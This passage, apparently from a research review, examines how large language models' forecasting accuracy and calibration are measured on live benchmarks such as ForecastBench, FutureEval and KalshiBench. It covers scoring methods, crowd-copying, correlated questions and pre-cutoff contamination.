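A live benchmark collects forecasts before the events happen and grades them afterwards. This takes care of most of the checks above, because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The organizers write a question that names the event, the deadline and the source that will settle it, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month's time, according to Wikipedia.
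2. Each forecaster submits a probability by a set time. The organizers store it with a timestamp and accept no later changes.
3. Everyone waits.
4. The organizers check the source and record the outcome.
5. They score the stored forecasts, for example with the Brier score.

A model can't have read about an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whatever its real training cutoff is. Letting it search the web can't reveal the outcome either. The model also can't deduce the answer from the date of the test, and the question writer can't favor events that later made the news.

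Even when the events have not happened yet, a model can copy other people's forecasts, and the organizers can record the wrong outcome. Counting only resolved questions can also skew the sample toward "yes" outcomes, as in backtests, because a question that resolves before its deadline usually resolves "yes".

These benchmarks also can't rule out memorized answers from models trained after the outcomes are public. Models from different years therefore have to answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare.

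### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares models with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design, which drew on nine sources:

| Source | Type | Questions available |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market | 18 |
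| Manifold | Market | 405 |
| Metaculus | Market | 722 |
| Polymarket | Market | 915 |
| ACLED (conflicts and protests) | Data | 3,220 |
| DBnomics (temperatures in France) | Data | 52 |
| FRED (economic statistics) | Data | 166 |
| Wikipedia (such as sports records and chess rankings) | Data | 428 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | Data | 509 |

Market questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. A program writes the data questions from templates. One template is for questions about whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as riots, in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the past year. ACLED supplied half of all the questions, so the organizers drew equal numbers from each source.

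A new round of 1,000 questions started every two weeks. Half of them paired two simpler questions, such as whether the S&P 500 would reach a record high and whether the US would enter a recession. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes, which tests whether they recognize that the two events are related. Each data question had eight deadlines, from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

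The organizers generated the questions ten days before the forecasts were due, to leave time for surveying people. Developers received the 1,000 questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which was too little time to answer them by hand. Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the simple questions, and the median forecast of each group served as a human baseline.

#### Scoring questions that are still open

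Many market questions stay open for months or years. Until a question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. If the model's forecast is 70% and the crowd's is 80%, the score is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. If the event then happens, the score becomes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

There is a good argument for this. If an event's true chance is p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of

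(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the same for every forecaster. So if the crowd's forecast equals p, distance from the crowd ranks forecasters as their final scores would on average, but with less luck. Including open questions also avoids the bias towards early "yes" answers. But a model that copies the crowd gets a nearly perfect score, and if the crowd is wrong, a more accurate model gets a worse score until the crowd updates its forecast.

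#### Adjusting for difficulty

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) described a redesign. Each round now had 250 market questions and 250 data questions, and the two types counted equally toward the overall score. A "Baseline" leaderboard tested models without tools or market prices, while a "Tournament" leaderboard allowed search, extra training and combinations of models. New models appeared on the leaderboard only after 50 days, so that there would be enough results to score them reliably.

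The redesign also adjusted Brier scores for difficulty, so that forecasters would not gain from getting easier questions. For market questions, the market's own Brier score serves as the measure of difficulty. For data questions, a statistical model splits each score into parts:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

This method can compare forecasters who never answered the same question, through other forecasters whose questions overlap with theirs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.05 in 2024, and GPT-4.5 beat that same model by 0.03 in 2025. The method would then put the superforecasters ahead of GPT-4.5 by 0.02.

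This assumes that the older model forecast as well in 2025 as in 2024. But its knowledge was a year more out of date by then, so it may have forecast less accurately, which would make GPT-4.5 look closer to the superforecasters than it was. The effect may be small because the prompts for data questions include the latest value of the series.

#### The Brier Index

The main score changed again in 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

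Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and answering 50% every time scores 50%. At the time, the superforecasters had an index of 70.6% and the two best AI systems had 67.9%, based on Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. The index measures how close a forecaster's probabilities were to the outcomes, not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't has an index of only 51%, despite being on the right side of every question.

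The researchers first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question where the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70, so forecasters can raise their expected index by exaggerating. Kučinskas and colleagues showed that this incentive almost disappears with as few as ten independent questions. The ranking on ForecastBench is unaffected because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the index.

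### Likely parity in July 2026

In the first ForecastBench results, the superforecasters were more accurate than the best model (p < 0.001), and the best models did about as well as the public. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and the public had fallen to 22nd place. Bastani and colleagues used a linear extrapolation to project that models would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026. A later version of the projection, using the Brier Index, gave May 2027.

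Models caught up sooner than either projection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the Tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final forecast.

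The test checked whether each system's result was consistent with being exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it, because too little data could also produce high values. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead.

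Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. A system can appear on that leaderboard once 225 of its data questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, so these rankings are based on very short-term forecasts.

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the July result depends on the chain of comparisons across two years. The institute says this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

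Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, also objects to the questions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute regards market questions as the better test of judgment about new, one-off events, so the objection weakens the part of the July finding about such events, but not the finding about overall accuracy on the benchmark's own mix of questions.

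### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, has a more current human baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus reports that 173 forecasting bots competed on 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records on its site, answered 99 of those questions. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

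The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared a team of the ten professionals with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their scores on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

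The teams' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

If the bots gave a 50% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 60%, the score is −18.2. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
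| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.935) |

An average of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The shortfall was about 1% in spring 2026 and about 0.3% in summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the source of the summer figures, reports no significant change from spring (p = 0.784).

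The interval for spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, although the number of questions was similar (99 and 93). The two teams must therefore have differed much less on individual questions. The obvious explanation is that the bots improved, but the teams could also have converged partly because people used AI. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

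In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Some details of the scoring favored the bots. In spring, they beat the professionals on numerical questions (3.47) but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51). The site's software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bots also put all their probability on whole numbers. This raises a bot's score even if it knows no more about the answer, and people can't easily do the same because they enter their forecasts by hand. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. With so few numerical questions, the bots' lead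 on them could also be luck.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, during the summer cup, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the cup.

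De Neufville, who works with Preseen, said such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. With about fifty questions and many entrants, the winner is likely to be good and lucky. The cup is therefore weaker evidence than FutureEval of how the best bots compare with the best people, though both suggest the gap is now small.

### Copying the crowd

GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench's market questions in October 2025, mainly because it copied the market prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Markets are accurate, so a model that copies them gets a good score, but that score isn't evidence of the model's own accuracy or calibration.

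Organizers can hide the crowd's forecast, as the Baseline leaderboard does, and FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts for the same reason. But a model with web search may find a prediction market on the same event. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't examine whether the top systems were doing this. Early in 2026, Cassi's leading entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. Adjusting forecasts this way is sensible, but it obscures how much the system adds.

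Paleka and colleagues propose showing models the crowd's forecast and scoring them only on how much they improve on it. This improvement can be measured as the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, as in Zhang and Stadie's tests. A model that copies the crowd exactly scores zero, and one that departs from the crowd gains only if it tends to move in the right direction.

The drawback is that a real edge over the crowd is small and hard to detect. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, and a model correctly gives it 70%. Measured by Brier score, the model beats the crowd by 0.07 if the event happens and trails it by 0.13 if it doesn't, so its expected edge is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for the expected edge to be two standard errors above zero. Yet a 10-point improvement on the crowd would be very valuable to anyone who bets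 on the market.

To be fair, a benchmark must also compare the model's forecast with the crowd's forecast at the moment the model answers. The prices that ForecastBench gives to models are typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. If a model is scored against those old prices, it could appear to beat the crowd by looking up the latest price and copying it.

### One election, a hundred questions

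Many questions can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with coin flips that share a hidden cause, and their numbers can also be applied to an election. Suppose that in September 2024 a contest has 100 questions about US politics and the economy in 2025, and that the presidential election is a toss-up. Each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if the Republican wins and a one-third chance if the Democrat wins.

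An honest forecaster gives 50% on every question, because that is the chance before the election. One rival bets on a Republican win and gives 67% on everything. Another bets on a Democratic win and gives 33%. These are their expected Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecaster | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
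| Bets on the Republican (67%) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Bets on the Democrat (33%) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

Because the Brier score is proper, the honest forecaster has the best expected score, but would win only about 4% of such contests. In the rest, whichever rival guessed the election correctly would come first.

The contest also contains far less evidence than 100 questions suggest. Because of the election, the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of 1/9. For estimating how often the answer is "yes", the equivalent number of independent questions is

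n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 100 ÷ (1 + 99/9) ≈ 8.3

Asking 1,000 questions would raise the effective number of independent questions only to 8.9, and no number of questions could raise it above 9. In a record of 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% claims would come true about 67% or 33% of the time, depending on the election result, so the forecaster would look miscalibrated by about 17 points.

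Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately tried to maximize the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They think it is unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. Even if no model does this on purpose, when hundreds of bots enter a contest, some will happen to favor the correct outcome of the season's main event, and their high ranks will tend to overstate their skill.

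The best remedy is to test forecasters in several separate periods, with forecasts made on dates far enough apart that any one election is undecided in only one period. Later deadlines alone aren't enough, since forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and 2026 could all depend on the same election. ForecastBench's rounds are only two weeks apart, so they don't provide fully independent evidence, and neither do several deadlines for the same data series.

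Drawing questions from many fields, as ForecastBench does, also helps, though the range of topics is still narrow. In FutureEval, Metaculus gives some related questions less weight, but only questions that the professionals don't answer. Even a broad set of questions can depend on one large event, such as a pandemic.

### Wrong grades and long waits

A live benchmark can still record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, one of ForecastBench's sources, has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially. Questions can also be ambiguous. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament, which keeps doubtful grades out of the scores but also discards the forecasts. For questions about data, ForecastBench uses the latest available figures, so an outcome it has already scored can change when an agency revises its statistics.

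One wrongly recorded outcome can greatly affect the comparison between two forecasters with similar scores. Suppose the bots give 99% to an event, the professionals give 97%, and the event happens. The bots should get a head-to-head score of about 2. If Metaculus mistakenly recorded that the event hadn't happened, the bots would get 100 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.03), or about −110. Over 99 questions, this mistake would lower the bots' average by 1.13, nearly as much as the gap between the teams in spring 2026. It would affect a comparison of Brier scores much less. The bots' score on the question would worsen by 0.98 and the professionals' by 0.94, so the average difference between them would change by only about 0.0004.

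Forecasts of distant events are the hardest to test by waiting for the outcome. A ten-year forecast from July 2024 will resolve in July 2034, when hardly anyone will still be using the model that made it. Most results so far concern the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these are mostly data questions with short deadlines. A model might do well on them by predicting little change within a week, but that is a much worse prediction over ten years.

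Scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast gives an earlier result, but it works only for market questions and rewards copying the crowd. Waiting for the questions to resolve avoids this problem, but the system may change in the meantime. Cassi refined its system between January and July 2026, and Metaculus lets outside developers update their bots during a tournament. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged for the whole season, so each bot's score describes a single system.

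## Calibration measured on events after training

Live benchmarks usually rank forecasters by overall scores, which mix calibration with discrimination. Only a few studies have measured calibration itself on events after training. In tests on prediction-market questions and World Cup matches, published calibration errors range from about 0.04 to 0.40, but the highest figures probably come from a scoring mistake.

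### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions covered 46 days in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved "yes". The models had no search tools and saw no market prices. Each wrote some reasoning, answered "yes" or "no", and rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100. The reported ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

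The questions start very close to the training cutoff, which Nel lists as October 2025 for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But the models showed little sign of knowing the outcomes, since they were right only 64–69% of the time and always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

#### A probable scoring mistake

In GPT-5.2's top bin, the average confidence was 95.9% and the reported "accuracy" was 33.7%. This "accuracy" is probably the share of questions that resolved "yes", whatever the model had answered. Multiplying each bin's "accuracy" by its number of forecasts and adding the results gives 121 successes in 300, or about 40%. Exactly 121 questions resolved "yes", while GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly (65.3%).

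That scoring is correct if the model's number is the probability of "yes". But GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, so "no" with a confidence of 95 meant it was 95% sure the event would not happen. The scoring would then have treated this as a 95% forecast that the event would happen, and counted a correct answer as a bad miss. This is an inference from the published tables, and checking it would require the model's original replies.

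Another of Nel's figures supports it. When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, its answers were wrong 27.7% of the time. If its accuracy in the top bin had been 33.7%, about two thirds of those answers would have been wrong.

An error rate of 27.7% still shows overconfidence, since it should have been below 10%. The rate is based on about 100 answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 37%.

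Nel also reports each model's average confidence, apparently counting a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". This average is nearly the same whichever reading of the instruction a model followed, so comparing it with accuracy is safer than using the reported ECE.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
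| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

Only Claude's numbers mostly match its answers, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 looks reliable. The other three models seem to have used the scale both ways. All five were overconfident on average, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out.

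If the inference is right, GPT-5.2's ECE for its own answers would be at least 0.15, because an ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap. Nel reports a Brier score of 0.433, far worse than the 0.24 from forecasting 40% every time, and concludes that the model did worse than uninformed guessing. A rough recalculation from the published averages, based on the same inference, gives about 0.25, which is close to the score from guessing.

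Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The three models the paper describes as reasoning models still have the largest gaps. But they come from three different companies, and a comparison of five models can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in training.

#### What 20 forecasts can show

Even Claude's record, which looks sound, is imprecise at high confidence. Claude made 20 forecasts of 90% or more, averaging 94.6%, and 14 of the events happened. That is a rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%, so Claude's overconfidence at this level could be anywhere from about 10 to 47 percentage points.

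Those 20 forecasts are still good evidence of some overconfidence. If Claude had been calibrated and the questions independent, six or more misses would occur in only about one in 2,000 such sets. Adding the forecasts at the other end of the scale narrows the estimate. Claude gave 36 events a chance below 10%, and seven of them happened. Across both ends, Claude was about 95% confident in 56 forecasts and right on 43 of them (77%, with an interval of 64% to 86%).

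Small bins also inflate the ECE because it uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of canceling. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 300 forecasts as Claude would get an ECE of about 0.06 on average. Nel compares the models with superforecasters, whose ECE is about 0.03 to 0.05 according to the paper, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically score above that range on a test of this size.

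### Prophet Arena

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) also used questions from Kalshi but found much smaller errors. Their live benchmark, Prophet Arena, collected forecasts from 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. These events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets in total, since one event can have many, such as one for each team that could win a championship.

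Every model received the same news reports, gathered by a search agent based on GPT-4o, along with the latest market prices and trading volumes. It then stated a probability for each market. The researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment. These are the results for the five models they highlight:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
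|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market prices | 0.069 | 0.187 |

Some of the weaker models had an ECE of up to 0.2.

A model could get a good result here by staying close to the market prices it was given. The five models must have done more than copy those prices, because all of them had a slightly lower ECE than the market. But they weren't clearly better forecasters than the market, because only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, and its lead of 0.003 was well within the margin of error.

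The mix of markets probably helps too. When 30 teams can win a title, most of the forecasts should be close to zero, and a model can easily be well calibrated on the teams with almost no chance, as with the cardinals in the conclave. When Yang and colleagues compared the best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, with the worst, the two were similar in the middle of the scale, and o3's advantage came mostly from forecasts below 10% and above 90%.

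### The 2026 World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, which ran from June 11 to July 19, 2026. About 24 hours before each match, each assistant searched the web and gave probabilities for the three possible results after 90 minutes (a win for either team or a draw). The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the probability an assistant gave to its most likely result with how often that result occurred. The ECE was 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT (with GPT-5.5) and 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8.

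All four assistants were underconfident, unlike the models in KalshiBench, probably because favorites did unusually well. Teams that the betting odds gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so the odds looked underconfident too. The assistants' probabilities for the first-listed team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with those odds, and all four picked the same outcome in 92% of matches. Their results are therefore far from independent, and a tournament with more upsets could have made all four look overconfident.

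The sample is also small. With about 20 matches in a bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an ECE of around 0.08 by chance. Ding and colleagues warn that the differences between the assistants have wide intervals. Gemini had the lowest ECE, but its forecasts were the worst of the four by Brier score.

### FOReCAst

In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested 13 older models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, on questions from Metaculus. Each model answered between 145 and 401 yes-or-no questions without search, and models with later cutoffs answered fewer. They calculated confidence from token probabilities because most of the models failed to state usable percentages.

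Their calibration scores can't be compared with an ECE. They call the measure a modified Brier score, but it compares the model's confidence with a target based on the crowd's last forecast. If the crowd gave the actual outcome a probability of P, the target is

target = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

If the crowd gave an event a 90% chance, the target is 0.70. A model that also gave 90% would receive a penalty of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, even though it agreed with the crowd and the event happened. The target never exceeds 0.73, so confident forecasts are penalized however reliable they are.

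The reported scores, which range from 0.32 to 0.82, also don't seem to fit the formula. A question can score above about 0.53 only if the crowd gave the actual outcome less than a 25% chance. An average of 0.82 would mean the crowd was badly wrong on most questions just before they resolved, so the researchers may have computed the scores differently. Either way, FOReCAst provides little evidence of how often the models' confident claims came true.

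### Live tournaments

The FutureEval tournaments could in principle show calibration curves for bots and professional forecasters on the same events, but the text of Metaculus's spring 2026 report gives no calibration error for either group. The report compares the groups using scores that reward calibration but don't measure it separately.

A calibration curve from the 99 questions that both groups answered would be very noisy. Only 63 of them were yes-or-no questions, or about six per bin with ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated team could easily get an ECE of around 0.1. The bots' larger set of 297 questions would give a more useful curve, but most of those questions have no human comparison.

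### Why the results differ

| Benchmark | Events | Information given | How confidence was measured | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench | 300 questions, October–November 2025 | Question and rules only | Stated number after a yes-or-no answer | 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, doubtful for the other four |
| Prophet Arena | 1,367 events up to October 11, 2025 | News and market prices | Stated probability of "yes" | 0.041–0.067 for five models, up to 0.2 for others |
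| World Cup | 104 matches, June–July 2026 | Web search, including betting odds | Stated probabilities for three outcomes | 0.068–0.116 |
| FOReCAst | 145–401 questions per model, after its cutoff | Question only | Token probabilities | No comparable figure |

Market prices are probably the main reason Prophet Arena's errors are smaller than KalshiBench's. Both benchmarks used Kalshi questions from periods close together. Newer models can't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 is more recent than Claude Sonnet 4 but had the higher error. Part of the difference is chance, because a sample of 300 questions inflates ECE much more than a sample of 72,136 markets does. The question mix also differs, with sports making up 76% of Prophet Arena's events and 28% of KalshiBench's questions.

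Search without prices seems to help calibration less. Wu and colleagues gave three models search results from before each model's cutoff and asked them multiple-choice questions about later scientific advances. With the search results, expected calibration error rose from 0.041 to 0.082 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.040 to 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fell from 0.332 to 0.309 for DeepSeek-R1. In the spring FutureEval tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and the differences in their scores were small enough to be due to chance.

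The form of the question can affect calibration more than whether the advance came before or after the cutoff. Across all the advances that Wu and colleagues tested, from both periods, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.031 on multiple-choice questions and 0.204 on yes-or-no questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0.014 and 0.216. Both models' accuracy was close to chance on the yes-or-no questions, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match it.

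How researchers ask for confidence matters most when a model can misread the scale. Metaculus avoids KalshiBench's problem by having its own bots end with a single probability that the event will happen, with no separate yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues report that rewording the prompt or estimating the probabilities another way changed calibration little for most models.

Newer models may also do better, since most of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity with superforecasters is about overall accuracy, so it doesn't provide an updated calibration error.

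### The same model before and after its cutoff

At least two studies report the same model's calibration on events from before and after its training cutoff, but neither isolates the effect of memory.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them search or market prices. Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after June 30, 2025. The calibration part of Claude Opus's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.023 on the earlier questions and 0.012 on the later ones. Calibration looked better on the later questions, though the 95% intervals overlap (0.016–0.034 and 0.007–0.021). We would expect the opposite if remembered answers had hidden overconfidence.

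The later questions may have been easier. The study included two Qwen models with a cutoff of October 2023, whose training data could have contained at most the oldest outcomes. Their overall Brier scores improved by 0.021 and 0.030 on the later questions, compared with 0.010 to 0.031 for the four Claude models.

The dividing date is also too early. The researchers based it on the earliest cutoff among the Claude models, but a set of questions that is new to all of them has to start after the latest cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least 480 of the 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before its stated cutoff of January 2026. The problem is much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 51 of 1,501 questions.

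There was still a faint sign that the models remembered some famous outcomes. On the earlier questions, all four Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded markets than on the least traded ones, but on the later questions they did slightly worse on the heavily traded markets. The comparison uses Brier scores, so it doesn't show an effect on calibration.

Wu and colleagues, whose main before-and-after comparison concerned accuracy, also give calibration errors for a subset of 500 advances. These are the figures without search:

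| Model | Advances before / after cutoff | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, true claims | ECE, altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 377 / 123 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.338 → 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 119 / 381 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.497 → 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 214 / 286 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.187 → 0.193 |

The last two columns are yes-or-no questions. All three models had a higher error on the true claims after the cutoff, but this may not be an effect of memory. The correct answer to every one of those questions is "yes", so a model that tends to say "no" will look badly calibrated whatever it remembers. The altered claims, where the correct answer is "no", penalize a tendency to say "yes" instead, and GPT-5.4's error on them fell after the cutoff. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a higher error after its cutoff in all three columns, and that could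 also have a cause other than memory, because the researchers didn't match the earlier and later advances for difficulty.

A better comparison would need a separate dividing date for each model. The later set of questions should start after the model's release, and the two sets should have the same format and a similar share of "yes" outcomes.

A study of calibration would also need evidence that the sets are equally difficult. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* compared human Brier scores on its two sets, but a calibration study should compare the humans' calibration as well.

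Researchers would then have to check which earlier outcomes the model remembers. When Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before their cutoffs, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every category, but nearly all of their supposed memories about weather and politics were wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tests recall and forecasting separately in the same models. The forecasts are for markets that close in September 2026 or later, at least 19 months after the models' stated cutoffs. Asking the models to state their confidence in both tests would show whether they are as sure of their forecasts as of their memories.

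Finally, the sets would have to be large. Suppose a model's answers above 90% confidence are right 95% of the time before the cutoff and 85% after it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 140 such answers in each set. Claude Opus 4.5 was that confident, for or against an event, in 56 of its 300 KalshiBench forecasts, so at that rate each set would need about 750 questions.

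## How far a clean record carries over to other judgments

A clean, well-calibrated forecasting record is good evidence that a model's percentages can be trusted on similar questions. But a minister might ask how likely a carbon tax is to halve a country's emissions by 2045, and nobody has a graded record on causal questions about the distant future. In experiments, some calibration carries over to new kinds of questions, but not reliably enough to accept the percentages as stated.

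### A narrow range of questions

In a table by Paleka and colleagues, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions available to ForecastBench came from the conflict database ACLED. Only 259 (4%) were about science and technology, and 98 were about the environment and energy. Drawing equally from each source, as ForecastBench does, only partly corrects this imbalance, because the other sources are skewed too. Sports made up 468 of Polymarket's 914 questions, and Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day.

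Most of the questions graded so far also had short deadlines and a public history. A model forecasting riots or share prices can start from past figures, and one forecasting an election can often find a prediction market price. A model has much less to start from when the question is about a new technology or an untried policy. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision makers and warns that questions chosen any other way risk becoming "a parlor game".

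A narrow test can measure a broad skill, but in 2025 Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that forecasting benchmarks do. They mention ImageNet, a set of labeled photos, as an example of a narrow test that does. It includes a great many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn visual features that are useful for other images.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a recession is if the Democrats win the next election. These questions are hard to grade because the condition has to come true first. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a researcher needs about 500 questions to be able to grade 100.

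In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though it was probably on par with them on ordinary ones.

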